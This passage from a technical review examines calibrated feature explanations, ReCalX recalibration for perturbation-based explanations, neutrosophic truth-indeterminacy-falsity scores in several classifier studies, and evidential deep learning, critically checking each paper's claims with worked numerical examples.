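To explain a prediction, the method changes one feature, keeps the others fixed and runs Venn-Abers prediction on the altered case. For a categorical feature, such as type of housing, it tries every other value and averages the results. For a numerical feature, it finds a nearby threshold, substitutes the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the calibration data on the other side of it, and averages the results.

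The feature's weight is the merged probability for the original case minus the average merged probability for the altered ones:

weight = p − p′

The method finds the ends of the weight's interval by repeating the subtraction with the average upper and lower probabilities of the altered cases in place of p′.

For the applicant with p = 0.727, suppose income is either regular or irregular. Changing it from irregular to regular gives bounds of 0.50 and 0.60, which merge to 0.60 / 1.10, or 0.545. The weight of irregular income is then 0.727 − 0.545 = 0.182, with an interval from 0.727 − 0.60 = 0.127 to 0.727 − 0.50 = 0.227. The calibrated probability of default is therefore about 18 percentage points higher than it would be with a regular income, give or take 5.

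This interval is too narrow because it treats 0.727 as exact, although the probability for the original case could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. With both uncertainties included, the difference could be as small as 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 or as large as 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The display shows the interval for the original prediction as a grey band behind the bars, but the user has to combine the two intervals.

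Löfström and colleagues illustrate the display with a patient from a diabetes dataset, whose calibrated probability of having the disease is about 0.6. A glucose level above 106.5 adds 0.11. The patient's young age and a pregnancy count below 6.5 each subtract about 0.07. Blood pressure also slightly lowers the probability, but the interval for its effect includes zero, so it may not affect the prediction.

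The method can also present the altered cases as counterfactuals. Another example uses votes in the US Congress in 1984 to predict whether a member was a Republican or a Democrat. For one member, the model clearly predicts "Republican". Reversing a vote on freezing physicians' fees would change the prediction to "Democrat". Reversing a different vote would make the probability too uncertain for a clear prediction. Ordinary counterfactuals show only changes of class, so they would leave out this second case.

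Because the method does not fit a linear model, it avoids one of LIME's errors. In the invented "not good" review, changing one word at a time gives "good" a weight of −0.20, which has the correct sign, unlike the weight from LIME's linear fit. Changing one feature at a time works poorly, however, when two features can each support a prediction alone. If an applicant has both a recent bankruptcy and large unpaid debts, removing either one may barely change the probability, in which case both get weights near zero. Rules that change several features together can reveal such pairs, but there are many more combinations to test.

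Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) report in *Fast Calibrated Explanations* that Calibrated Explanations took an average of 0.220 seconds per explanation on 25 datasets, while their faster version took 0.002 seconds. The faster version scrambles or adds noise to each feature of the calibration set in advance and stores a separate calibrator for each, so it does not have to alter anything when a new case arrives. However, it gives up the thresholds and the counterfactuals, so its weight for income no longer shows how the prediction would change if this applicant had a regular income.

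### The guarantee and its assumption

Venn-Abers prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee that one of its two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, namely the one from the run that used the true label. To see what this means, take the upper probability for every applicant who later defaults and the lower probability for every applicant who later repays, and call this number P. Then

P(default | P = p) = p, for every p

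Among applicants for whom P is 0.80, for example, 80% default. The bank cannot know P in advance, because P depends on the outcome. But if the two bounds are 0.77 and 0.78, it hardly matters which one equals P.

The guarantee concerns groups of cases. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* goes further, concluding that "the interval must contain the true probability", but this need not hold for an individual applicant. If a classifier gives the same score to equal numbers of people whose real chance of default is 0.50 and people whose chance is 1.00, they all get an interval around 0.75 that contains neither probability.

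The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that any order of them is equally likely. In practice, the new applicant must come from the same population as the past ones, under the same conditions. Suppose a recession raises the default rate among applicants with a certain score from 78% to 90%. The block of 99 past applicants with 77 defaults would still give an interval from 0.77 to 0.78, because the calibration data predate the recession. The bank could collect a new calibration set, but it would have to wait until enough new loans had ended in repayment or default.

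Even without a recession, the guarantee does not strictly cover the feature weights, because they depend on altered cases, which are artificial and have no true label. In the diabetes example, the method replaces the young patient's number of pregnancies with typical values above 6.5. The resulting patient is still young but has had seven or more pregnancies, and may not resemble anyone in the calibration set. Venn-Abers prediction will still produce an interval for this patient, but exchangeability gives no reason to trust it.

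### Tests on 25 datasets

Löfström and colleagues tested the stability of their explanations on 25 two-class datasets, using random forests and XGBoost, two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. When they explained the same 20 cases 30 times with the same model and calibration set, the weights were identical except for rounding errors. This result follows from the method's design, because Calibrated Explanations changes feature values systematically, while LIME changes them at random.

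The researchers then drew new training and calibration data 30 times and trained a new model each time. The variance of the most influential feature's weight averaged 0.015 for XGBoost and 0.012 for random forests. The models' own probabilities had a similar variance, 0.016, and the researchers concluded that the method was fairly robust.

These variances are large compared with the weights, though. A variance of 0.015 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12. On the diabetes data, the standard deviation was 0.13 for XGBoost and 0.12 for random forests, while the glucose weight in the example was 0.11. With a different sample of patients, that weight could easily have been nearly zero or twice as large. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a new model may use glucose differently. But a doctor who wants to know how glucose relates to diabetes, and not just how one model uses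 it, should treat the weight with more caution than its interval suggests.

The same group also tested how calibration affects LIME, again with random forests and XGBoost on 25 datasets. They calibrated the models with either Venn-Abers prediction or Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, before running LIME. The linear model inside a LIME explanation produces its own probability, which researchers can compare with the true labels. Better calibrated models had better calibrated explanations, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the explanations moved closer to that of the models.

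This supports the claim that explanations inherit a model's miscalibration. It does not show that calibration ranked the features more accurately, because checking that would require knowing their real importance. All of these tests were computational, and the 2023 paper left the question of how users perceive the explanations to later work.

### Masked inputs and miscalibration

LIME and SHAP alter their inputs much more drastically than Calibrated Explanations does. They may grey out half of a photograph or replace most of an applicant's details with averages. The classifier's training data usually contains nothing like these altered inputs, and developers normally calibrate the classifier on unaltered ones. Its scores may therefore be least reliable on the inputs that the explanation depends on.

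Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse this problem mathematically. They start with the predictive power of a set of features S, which measures how much those features help the classifier across all cases:

v(S) = average loss with every feature hidden − average loss with only S visible

The loss is minus the logarithm of the score for the right class. They prove that this quantity has three parts:

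v(S) = baseline bias + information − calibration error

- The baseline bias is the gap between the classifier's output when everything is hidden and the actual frequencies of the classes.
- The information is how much the classifier's output, with only S visible, reduces uncertainty about the true class.
- The calibration error is the average gap between the scores with only S visible and the actual frequencies. It uses a measure of distance between probabilities called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

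An invented example shows how much the last part can matter. Half of a bank's applicants default. When every feature is hidden, the classifier gives a score of 0.50, so the baseline bias is zero and the average loss is 0.69. When only income is visible, it gives half of the applicants a score of 0.95 for default and the other half 0.95 for repayment, but only 70% of these predictions are right. The average loss is now

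−0.7 × ln 0.95 − 0.3 × ln 0.05 = 0.93

The predictive power of income is therefore 0.69 − 0.93 = −0.24, even though income raises the classifier's accuracy from 50% to 70%. With calibrated scores of 0.70, the average loss would be 0.61 and the predictive power 0.08. The information is 0.08 in both cases, and the calibration error of 0.32 accounts for the difference in predictive power.

If the classifier is perfectly calibrated for every set of hidden features, predictive power equals information. This result applies to global explanations, which describe the importance of features across a whole dataset. For the explanation of a single prediction, Decker and colleagues prove a weaker result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the attributions and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

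2C + √(8 ln(1/δ))

Here C is the largest calibration error for any set of hidden features. This limit is too loose to be useful in practice. For 95% certainty, δ is 0.05 and the second term alone is 4.9, but Shapley values for scores between 0 and 1 lie between −1 and 1, so their squared differences cannot exceed 4. The case for recalibrating explanations of single predictions therefore depends on experiments.

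### ReCalX: a temperature for each amount of masking

Ordinary temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number, chosen on unaltered inputs. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, chooses a different number depending on how much of the input is hidden. Developers apply it in four steps:

1. They divide the range from 0% to 100% hidden into bins, usually ten.
2. For each bin, they take about 200 labelled examples and make ten randomly masked copies of each, with a share of hidden features that falls in the bin.
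3. They choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on these 2,000 copies, using the true labels.
4. When LIME or SHAP queries the classifier on a masked input, they divide the logits by the temperature for that input's bin.

Suppose a photograph has logits of 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "husky", and these logits stay the same when most of the picture is grey. The score for "wolf" is 0.95 in both cases, so an explanation would treat the hidden patches as irrelevant. If the temperature is 1 for the full picture and 4 for the mostly grey one, the second score drops to 0.68, and the explanation would attribute the difference of 0.27 to the hidden patches. The predicted class does not change, as with ordinary temperature scaling.

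The researchers tested ReCalX on four image classifiers and on two kinds of network for tabular data. They measured each calibration error on at least 5,000 examples not used to choose temperatures. The table gives the largest error at any amount of masking for six of their 16 tests. For comparison, the classifier that gave scores of 0.95 and was right 70% of the time had an error of 0.32.

| Classifier and data | No recalibration | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
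|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121, photographs | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT, photographs | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP, photographs | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Simple neural network, credit data | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| ResNet for tables, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

ReCalX reduced the largest error in all 16 tests, by between 6.9% and 97.4%. Ordinary temperature scaling increased that error in seven of the eight tabular tests and in both tests of ViT. Recalibrating a model to make its confidence scores more accurate can therefore make its explanations less reliable.

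Errors usually grew as more of the input was hidden, but ResNet50's were largest when little was hidden, so one temperature for all masked inputs would not be enough. In the tabular tests, errors tended to be smallest at low levels of masking. That is reassuring for Calibrated Explanations, which changes only one feature at a time, although the researchers did not test it.

ReCalX sets the temperature by how much of the input is hidden, regardless of which features are hidden. A loan application without the income and one without the telephone number get the same temperature, although hiding the income probably reduces the classifier's accuracy more. Scores can then be too high for one and too low for the other while appearing calibrated on average. ReCalX also does not produce intervals, so its attributions include no measure of uncertainty.

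### Whether the explanations improve

Decker and colleagues' most direct evidence that ReCalX improves explanations is a retraining test. They ranked the features of each tabular dataset by importance, with and without ReCalX, then removed the top features and retrained the network. Removing the features that matter most should make the retrained network perform much worse. On an electricity price dataset, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. Wherever the two rankings differed, the ReCalX ranking led to the larger loss.

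This test does not depend on anyone's opinion of what makes a good explanation. But it evaluates an average ranking over 1,000 cases, whereas a loan officer or doctor usually sees the explanation of one case. It also measures what a newly trained network needs, which may differ from what the original network used.

A second test measured how much explanations of 200 photographs changed after tiny changes to the pixels. For LIME on ViT with blanked-out patches, average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16, and it also fell for every other combination of classifier, explanation method and type of masking. Lower sensitivity is desirable, but it does not make an explanation accurate, because a method that produced the same heat map for every photograph would have a sensitivity of zero.

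*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier workshop paper on ReCalX, compared heat maps with existing annotations in which people had marked the parts of photographs that helped them recognise an object. For Shapley values on DenseNet, the rank correlation between the heat map and the annotations rose from 0.164 to 0.240, a relative improvement of 46%, but the agreement was still weak. The gains with LIME were smaller, for example from 0.193 to 0.210 on the same network.

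They also measured the share of positive attribution that fell inside a box around the labelled object. After recalibration, this share rose from 36.2% to 38.2% for Shapley values on DenseNet and from 31.3% to 31.6% for LIME on ViT, so most of the positive attribution was still outside the box.

Agreement with people doesn't reliably show that a heat map is accurate. The husky classifier from the LIME experiment relied on snow, so an accurate heat map would highlight the background and score badly on both measures. A heat map that wrongly highlighted the animal would score well and make a wrong prediction look more convincing.

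The workshop paper describes its results as better alignment with human perception. This was calculated from a comparison with annotations made before ReCalX existed, not measured in a user study. Neither paper tested whether people who see recalibrated explanations are better at noticing wrong predictions.

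## Neutrosophic scores: truth, indeterminacy and falsity

Calibrated Explanations replaces a single probability with an interval. Neutrosophic logic uses three numbers: a degree of truth (T), a degree of indeterminacy (I) and a degree of falsity (F). The mathematician Florentin Smarandache set out the idea in the 1990s in *A Unifying Field in Logics*, and several research groups have since attached such triples to classifier predictions. They hope that a separate number for indeterminacy will show users which predictions to doubt. But most of these systems calculate all three numbers from the same class probabilities as the confidence score, so the triple cannot contain more information than those probabilities.

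### Three degrees with no fixed sum

In probability theory, a statement and its negation share a total of 1. If an applicant's chance of default is 0.7, the chance of repayment must be 0.3. A neutrosophic set drops this rule. In the definition given by *A Dynamic Survey of Fuzzy, Intuitionistic Fuzzy, Neutrosophic, Plithogenic, and Extensional Sets* (2026), each element x has three values between 0 and 1, and their sum only has to satisfy

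0 ≤ T(x) + I(x) + F(x) ≤ 3

In *Neutrosophic Set is a Generalization of Intuitionistic Fuzzy Set* (2019), Smarandache interprets three scores that sum to less than 1 as incomplete information, and scores that sum to more than 1 as contradictory information from different sources.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant will default. An employer's records point strongly to default and a credit agency's records point just as strongly to repayment, which might give T = 0.8, I = 0.1 and F = 0.8. The bank has hardly any records on a second applicant, which might give T = 0.1, I = 0.6 and F = 0.1. A single probability would likely be 0.5 in both cases, but the loan officer should check the first applicant's records against each other and ask the second applicant for more documents.

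This freedom makes the numbers harder to check. Users can test a probability of 0.8 for calibration, but the definition of a neutrosophic set does not specify how often a prediction with T = 0.8 should come true, especially if F is also 0.8. Developers have to define what the scores mean through the formulas they choose, and many of those formulas restore the fixed sum. Even in the survey's delivery example, T is 0.7205 and F is 0.2795, which is 1 − T.

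### How NeutroSENSE calculates a triple

Al-Masri (2025), in *Deciding When Not to Decide*, describes NeutroSENSE, which looks for attacks on networks of connected devices. It sorts network activity into eight classes, one for normal traffic and seven for kinds of attack, and is meant to pass doubtful cases to a human analyst. It works in five steps:

1. Three classifiers each give a probability to every class. Two are a random forest and XGBoost. The third, logistic regression, is a simpler model that adds up weighted features.
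2. The system averages the three sets of probabilities.
3. It sets T to the highest average probability and F to the sum of the other seven.
4. It sets I to the normalized entropy of the averages, I = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 8.
5. It flags the prediction for review if I is above a threshold, such as 0.4.

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. I is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if each of the eight classes has 0.125.

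In an invented case, the three classifiers assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10 to "denial of service", an attack that floods a device with requests. They assign the remaining probability to "distributed denial of service", the same attack from many machines at once. The averages are 0.60 and 0.40, so T is 0.60, F is 0.40 and I is 0.673 / 2.079, or 0.32.

In Al-Masri's tests, a high indeterminacy score (I) was a useful warning that a prediction might be wrong. The score averaged 0.62 for wrong predictions and 0.24 for right ones. Accuracy was 97.31% over all predictions and more than 99.8% over those with a score of at most 0.4. More than 12,000 predictions scored above 0.4.

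The test data make these results look better than they might be in use. Al-Masri drew the test set after balancing the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of rare classes by interpolating between similar real ones. Some test examples may therefore lie between two training examples, which makes them easier to classify than new traffic. Balancing also gave the test set a smaller share of normal traffic, on which the ensemble did worst, than the original data had. Al-Masri kept a separate set with the original class proportions but reported only the individual classifiers' results on it, including 97.97% accuracy for XGBoost.

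Al-Masri also acknowledges that the study did not compare I with other uncertainty measures such as entropy. Comparing it with entropy would have shown no difference, because I is entropy. Comparing I with T, the ordinary confidence score, would have been informative instead. F adds no information beyond T, because it is always 1 − T. The sum T + I + F is therefore 1 + I, which is above 1 unless the classifier is completely certain. By Smarandache's reading, almost every prediction would rest on contradictory information, and none on incomplete information.

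Al-Masri also tried a separate threshold for each class, set so that 20% of I values exceeded it. This flags about a fifth of the predictions however many are wrong. The overall error rate was 2.69%, so at least 86% of the flagged predictions would be correct even if they included every error.

### Errors that pass unflagged

Suppose NeutroSENSE wrongly labels a harmless connection "malware" with an average probability of 0.95, and the other seven classes share the remaining 0.05 evenly. Each of them has about 0.007, and

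I = (0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 4.942) / 2.079 = 0.14

The triple is T = 0.95, I = 0.14 and F = 0.05, and the prediction is not flagged. An analyst would see three reassuring numbers instead of one, but all three come from the same overconfident probabilities.

Calibration could have changed the outcome. If only 70% of predictions with a score of 0.95 are right, a calibrated classifier would give "malware" a probability of 0.70. If the other classes shared the remaining 0.30 evenly, indeterminacy (I) would rise to 0.57 and the system would flag the case. Overconfidence lowers both indeterminacy and falsity (F), so a developer would need to calibrate the probabilities before calculating the triple. Al-Masri does not report checking their calibration. Training on artificially balanced classes may have distorted the probabilities, because rare attacks appeared as often as normal traffic in the training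 data.

The threshold also misses ties. If two classes have a probability of 0.5 each, I is ln 2 / ln 8, or one third. This is the highest value that a split between two of the eight classes can produce, so a threshold of 0.4 never flags such a split. Al-Masri introduces NeutroSENSE with the example of a detector that gives "attack" 51% and "normal" 49% and raises an alert anyway. If the whole 51% belongs to one type of attack, I is 0.33 and NeutroSENSE would not flag the prediction.

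A prediction with the same T can have a much higher I. If one class has a probability of 0.5 and the other seven share the rest evenly, I is 0.80. If the probabilities are accurate, this prediction is wrong half the time, just like the tie. Here the analyst can use I to see whether there is one alternative to investigate or seven, but a higher I does not mean the prediction is more likely to be wrong.

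Averaging also hides whether the classifiers disagreed. In the denial-of-service case, one classifier strongly disagreed with the other two, but the triple would have been identical if all three had given the attack a probability of 0.60. Such shared doubt might be aleatoric, because the two kinds of attack look alike. Sharp disagreement is closer to epistemic uncertainty, because it suggests that the classifiers learned different things from the training data. The indeterminacy score I mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, although Al-Masri calls it a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

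### Bearings at an unfamiliar speed

Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026), who favour the neutrosophic approach, have since given the same type of ensemble a harder test. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, they used vibrations to classify machine bearings as normal or as having one of three faults. They recognised that F = 1 − T is redundant and set F to the second-highest probability instead. They kept entropy as one measure of indeterminacy and added another, the share of the three classifiers that disagreed with the ensemble's prediction.

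They trained the ensemble on bearings turning at 600 and 800 rpm and tested it at 1,000 rpm. Its accuracy was only 40.6%, whereas always predicting "normal" would have scored 50.0%. Users most need a warning in situations like this.

To compare the scores, the researchers accepted predictions one by one, from most to least certain, and averaged the error rate across the steps. A lower average means that more of the errors came near the end.

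| Score used for ranking | Average error rate | Accuracy on the most certain half |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.392 | 55.8% |
| Highest probability (T) | 0.405 | 53.4% |
| Gap between T and F | 0.422 | 50.3% |
| Disagreement between classifiers | 0.445 | 52.1% |
| Logistic regression alone, by its own confidence | 0.377 | 57.5% |

Entropy was slightly better than T. Combining entropy with disagreement hardly helped. Even the best combined rule, chosen with hindsight, lowered the average error rate only from 0.391543 to 0.391497.

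Logistic regression alone did best, but mainly because it made fewer mistakes. It was right on 57.9% of test cases and on 57.5% of its most confident half, so its confidence score did little to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Selecting cases by entropy raised the ensemble's accuracy from 40.6% to 55.8%. The comparison is a good reason to choose a better classifier, but it does not show that plain confidence is better than entropy at flagging likely errors.

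Showing when the classifiers disagree could still be useful. Among the half of predictions with the lowest entropy, the error rate was 28.2% when all three classifiers agreed and 63.7% when at least one did not. An engineer who saw only a low indeterminacy score (I) would miss that difference. These figures come from four recordings, one for each class, so they may not hold for other machines.

In another experiment, the researchers took models trained on this data and tested them on recordings from a different laboratory's bearings. Entropy fell, so the models appeared more certain about signals unlike those they had learned from. The researchers also trained two logistic regressions on separate descriptions of the same vibrations, one based on properties such as peak height and the other on frequencies. The two agreed 52.6% of the time on familiar bearings and 2.9% of the time on unfamiliar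 ones, so their disagreement rose, as a measure of uncertainty should. Their disagreement also ranked the first model's errors better than that model's own entropy did, with an average error rate of 0.287 against 0.365.

The second model has information that the first lacks, but a triple calculated from one set of averaged probabilities adds no information to them. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues themselves conclude that the neutrosophic framework has so far helped to organise uncertainty measures but has not been shown to improve decisions.

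### Medical, text and decision-rule systems

A medical system shows how much a triple can leave out. Parrales-Bravo, Caicedo-Quiroz and colleagues (2025), in *A Neutrosophic Random Forest Approach for Preeclamptic Risk Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a random forest on hospital records to predict preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. They then converted the probability of the predicted class into a triple with a fixed rule:

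| Probability of the predicted class | T | I | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| From 0.5 to below 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Below 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A prediction with a probability of 0.55 gets the same triple as one with 0.89, so the doctor learns less from the triple than from the original score. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the last row should never apply. The researchers recommend further examination when I is above 0.3, but their rule never produces a value above 0.3.

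The test set contained 49 women without preeclampsia and 17 with it. The model found 4 of the 17, which the paper reports as a specificity of 0.235 because it treats the healthy group as the positive class. Overall accuracy was 72.7%, lower than the 74.2% from predicting that every woman was healthy. Birth weight was among the two most influential features, but doctors know it only after delivery, when a prediction is too late to help.

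A doctor might reasonably read "T = 0.9" beside "no preeclampsia" as a 90% chance that the prediction is true. Parrales-Bravo and colleagues do not report how often such predictions were right. Of the 57 women the model classified as healthy at any level of confidence, 44 (77%) were healthy. T = 0.9 is the model's own confidence, rounded and renamed "truth", which makes it sound more like a fact about the patient.

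Abdel-Aziz, Ibrahim and Eldrandaly (2025), in *Responsible AI for Text Classification*, calculated triples from the output probabilities of classifiers on DBpedia, a collection of texts in 14 classes. An ensemble of older methods was about 97.3% accurate, and a version of the language model BERT about 99.8%. They report high T, low I and low F overall, with higher I for ambiguous texts. These scores are appropriate for classifiers that are nearly always right, but 99.8% accuracy means only about two errors per 1,000 texts, so we can learn little from the averages about how the triple behaves when a prediction is wrong.

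Yusuf (2022), in *Explainability in advanced manufacturing*, built classifiers from methods for ranking options on several criteria. Each classifier has one sub-model per class, and both sub-models compare the new case with both classes. Yusuf first added fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and later neutrosophic logic. A case can be very similar to both classes at once, so evidence for one class does not automatically count against the other.

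The explanations in the fuzzy version use agreement between the sub-models to describe how likely a classification is to be accurate. In one example from data on the *Titanic*, both sub-models classified a passenger as a survivor, and the text described the classification as more likely to be accurate, but the passenger had died. In an example from breast cancer data, the sub-models disagreed and the text described the classification as less likely to be accurate, but it was correct. Two examples can't establish an error rate, but the first shows how reporting agreement can add confidence to a wrong prediction. Two sub-models trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake.

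### Subjective logic and evidential networks

Subjective logic keeps a fixed sum and still has a separate number for lack of evidence. An opinion in this system consists of a belief in each class and an uncertainty, which together add up to 1. Sensoy and colleagues (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, applied it to neural networks. Their evidential network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each class, which can be zero or any positive number. For K classes, *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) gives the formulas as

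S = Σ eₖ + K

belief in class k = eₖ / S

uncertainty = K / S

With no evidence, every belief is 0 and the uncertainty is 1. The numbers eₖ + 1 are also the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each set of class probabilities is. The average probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S.

Suppose a network has 2 units of evidence for default and 1 unit for repayment by an applicant. The Dirichlet parameters are (3, 2), the average probability of default is 3/5, or 0.6, and the uncertainty is 2/5, or 0.4. With 299 units for default and 199 for repayment, the parameters are (300, 200). The average is still 0.6, but the uncertainty is 2/500, or 0.004. The standard deviation of the probability of default is 0.20 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

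NeutroSENSE's formulas use only the average probabilities, so they give these two cases the same scores. The table shows the scores for four invented loan applicants, with entropy divided by ln 2 because there are two classes.

| Dirichlet parameters | NeutroSENSE triple (T, I, F) | Belief in default | Belief in repayment | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0.60, 0.97, 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
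| (300, 200) | 0.60, 0.97, 0.40 | 0.598 | 0.398 | 0.004 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| (250, 250) | 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.004 |

*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls cases like the last two "balanced and uncertain" and "balanced and certain". An opinion distinguishes a lack of evidence from evenly divided evidence even though its parts always add up to 1, so neutrosophic scores don't need to total more than 1 to make this distinction.

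An evidential network, however, learns to output its evidence rather than counting similar past cases. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) explains that the training loss includes a term that pulls the distribution towards (1, 1, …, 1), so that inputs without evidence should get a high uncertainty. Training does not guarantee this for unfamiliar inputs. A network could output 299 units of evidence for a beekeeper even if the training data contained only two beekeepers.

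### Triples written by language models

A language model can write down T, I and F directly, so developers do not need a formula to produce them. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, tested this with four older OpenAI models, among them GPT-4o. They used five statements, each meant to represent one kind of uncertainty:

- a paradox: "This sentence is false"
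- ignorance: the number of stars in the universe is even
- vagueness: a man 1.75 metres tall is tall
- an ethical conflict: lying to save an innocent life is right and wrong at the same time
- an open future: it will rain in New York tomorrow

Each model judged each statement five times, which made 100 calls. The prompt described T, I and F as independent scores that did not need to add up to 1. In 66 of the 100 calls the sum was above 1, which the researchers call "hyper-truth". The share was 95% for the ethical conflict and between 50% and 70% for the other statements. A second prompt required the scores to add up to 1, which made hyper-truth impossible.

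Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache compare the 66% with a baseline of 50% and conclude that the models systematically prefer triples with a sum above 1. They reason that such triples fill half of the unit cube, the space of all possible triples. These triples actually fill 5/6 of the cube, so the baseline should be 83.3%. The remaining triples, with a sum of at most 1, form a pyramid in one corner of the cube. Its base is a triangle of area 1/2 and its height is 1, so its volume is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1, or 1/6. A baseline of 50% would be correct for sums above 1.5.

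The models produced sums above 1 less often than random numbers would. Language models tend to give round numbers, but even if T, I and F can only be multiples of 0.1, 78.5% of the possible triples have a sum above 1. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is 56.3% to 74.7%, which is below both baselines. Even the 95% rate for the ethical conflict is weak evidence of a preference for sums above 1, because random triples would sum to more than 1 in at least 19 of 20 calls about 13% of the time.

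Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, ran a similar experiment on five models from other companies and found sums above 1 in 104 of 124 valid calls, or 84%. Random triples would give almost exactly the same rate, so the percentage alone is not evidence of unusual insight into contradictions. The match does not show that the models answered at random, since some gave the same triple every time. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge that the prompt encourages such sums and do not claim to have measured a state inside the model.

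The averages are a better test of whether free sums help separate kinds of uncertainty. The table gives the average T, I and F under each prompt.

| Prompt | Paradox | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Any sum allowed | 0.12, 0.87, 0.37 | 0.16, 0.87, 0.28 |
| Sum must be 1 | 0.00, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.23, 0.48, 0.29 |

The two statements got nearly the same triple when the sum of the scores was free, but clearly different triples when it was fixed. The neutrosophic argument implies the opposite, although one statement of each kind is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

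The ethical statement fits the argument better. T and F averaged 0.61 and 0.47 when the scores could have any sum, compared with 0.34 and 0.15 when the sum was fixed. But the statement describes lying as both right and wrong, so a model could have reflected the conflict by giving it a high T and a low F. A clearer test would use the statement "lying to save an innocent life is right", where evidence on both sides should raise both T and F.

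Mason argues that three numbers cannot preserve the distinctions that neutrosophic logic was designed for. Mistral Medium 3.1 usually gave T = 0, I = 1 and F = 0 for the paradox, the number of stars and tomorrow's rain. The models also used the scale differently from one another. For the paradox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 0.5, 1 and 0.5 every time, and DeepSeek V3 gave 0.5 for all three.

Mason then asked the models to list what they could not assess, why, and how much it mattered. Mistral's triples for the paradox and the stars were again identical, but its lists for the paradox were about self-reference and those for the stars were about counting them. The two sets of descriptions shared only 6.6% of their words.

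Mason takes the small overlap as evidence that the lists recover the lost distinction. But the overlap may be small partly because of the subject matter, since a text about stars will share few words with one about a self-referring sentence. A fairer test would include several paradoxes and several unknown facts, and check whether the lists resemble each other within each kind. Mason's check on obvious truths such as "2 + 2 = 4" is more convincing. The average indeterminacy score (I) fell from 0.74 to 0.03, and the most serious limitation in each list became much milder, so the models were not simply giving the same kind of answer to every statement.

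In a last experiment, Mason removed all neutrosophic wording and asked three of the models what made each statement hard to judge. All ten themes from the earlier lists reappeared in every model's answers. A sentence such as "nobody can count the stars" may therefore be more useful to a reader than I = 1, and it does not require neutrosophic logic.

### Separating conflict from ignorance

The best argument for neutrosophic scores is that, unlike a single probability, they can distinguish conflict between sources from ignorance. Subjective logic already separates ignorance from evenly divided evidence, but a balanced opinion can still describe two different situations. In one, 250 of 500 similar applicants defaulted, so the uncertainty is aleatoric and further checks may not help. In the other, one reliable source indicates that this applicant will default and another indicates the opposite,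 so one of them is probably wrong and the loan officer can find out which. Scores calculated separately from each source could show this conflict if the system does not average them first.

Neither NeutroSENSE nor the preeclampsia model does this, because each starts from a single set of probabilities and so has no separate evidence to compare. The two bearing models with different features come closer, but they use the same vibrations, and describing their disagreement doesn't require neutrosophic theory.

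A convincing test would need cases in which researchers know the source of the doubt. They could take loan records from two agencies, delete one agency's data for some applicants, make the two agencies' records contradict each other for others, and leave the rest unchanged. T and F would have to come from separate sources. The researchers would then check whether the triple identifies missing and contradictory records better than a calibrated probability combined with an evidential uncertainty or a simple measure of disagreement. They would also compare how many errors each method catches when each refers the same number of cases to a person. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues call for this kind of error comparison, at equal coverage or cost, and acknowledge that their own results do not yet meet that standard.

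Even a triple that passed this test might not help users. None of the experiments described here measured the decisions of analysts, doctors or loan officers who were shown neutrosophic scores, so it is unknown whether showing the scores reduces overreliance. The closest evidence comes from *NeutroStats-AI* (Lopezdomínguez Rivas, 2026), in which people assigned triples to language models' answers. Their agreement was 0.78 for T and 0.74 for F but only 0.61 for I, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper is a weak source, since its abstract claims that classical evaluation understates uncertainty by 34 to 67%, while its results show an average difference of 2.7 percentage points between accuracy and T. Still, if raters with written guidelines disagree most about indeterminacy, an analyst who sees "I = 0.14" without guidelines may not know how to interpret it.

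## Confidence scores and feature contributions in an income-prediction experiment

Researchers have tested ordinary confidence scores on users far more often than neutrosophic triples. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared two additions to a classifier's prediction, a confidence score and a chart of how much each feature contributed. The score helped people tell which predictions to accept but did not make their final answers more accurate. The chart had no detectable effect on either.

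### Guessing incomes from census records

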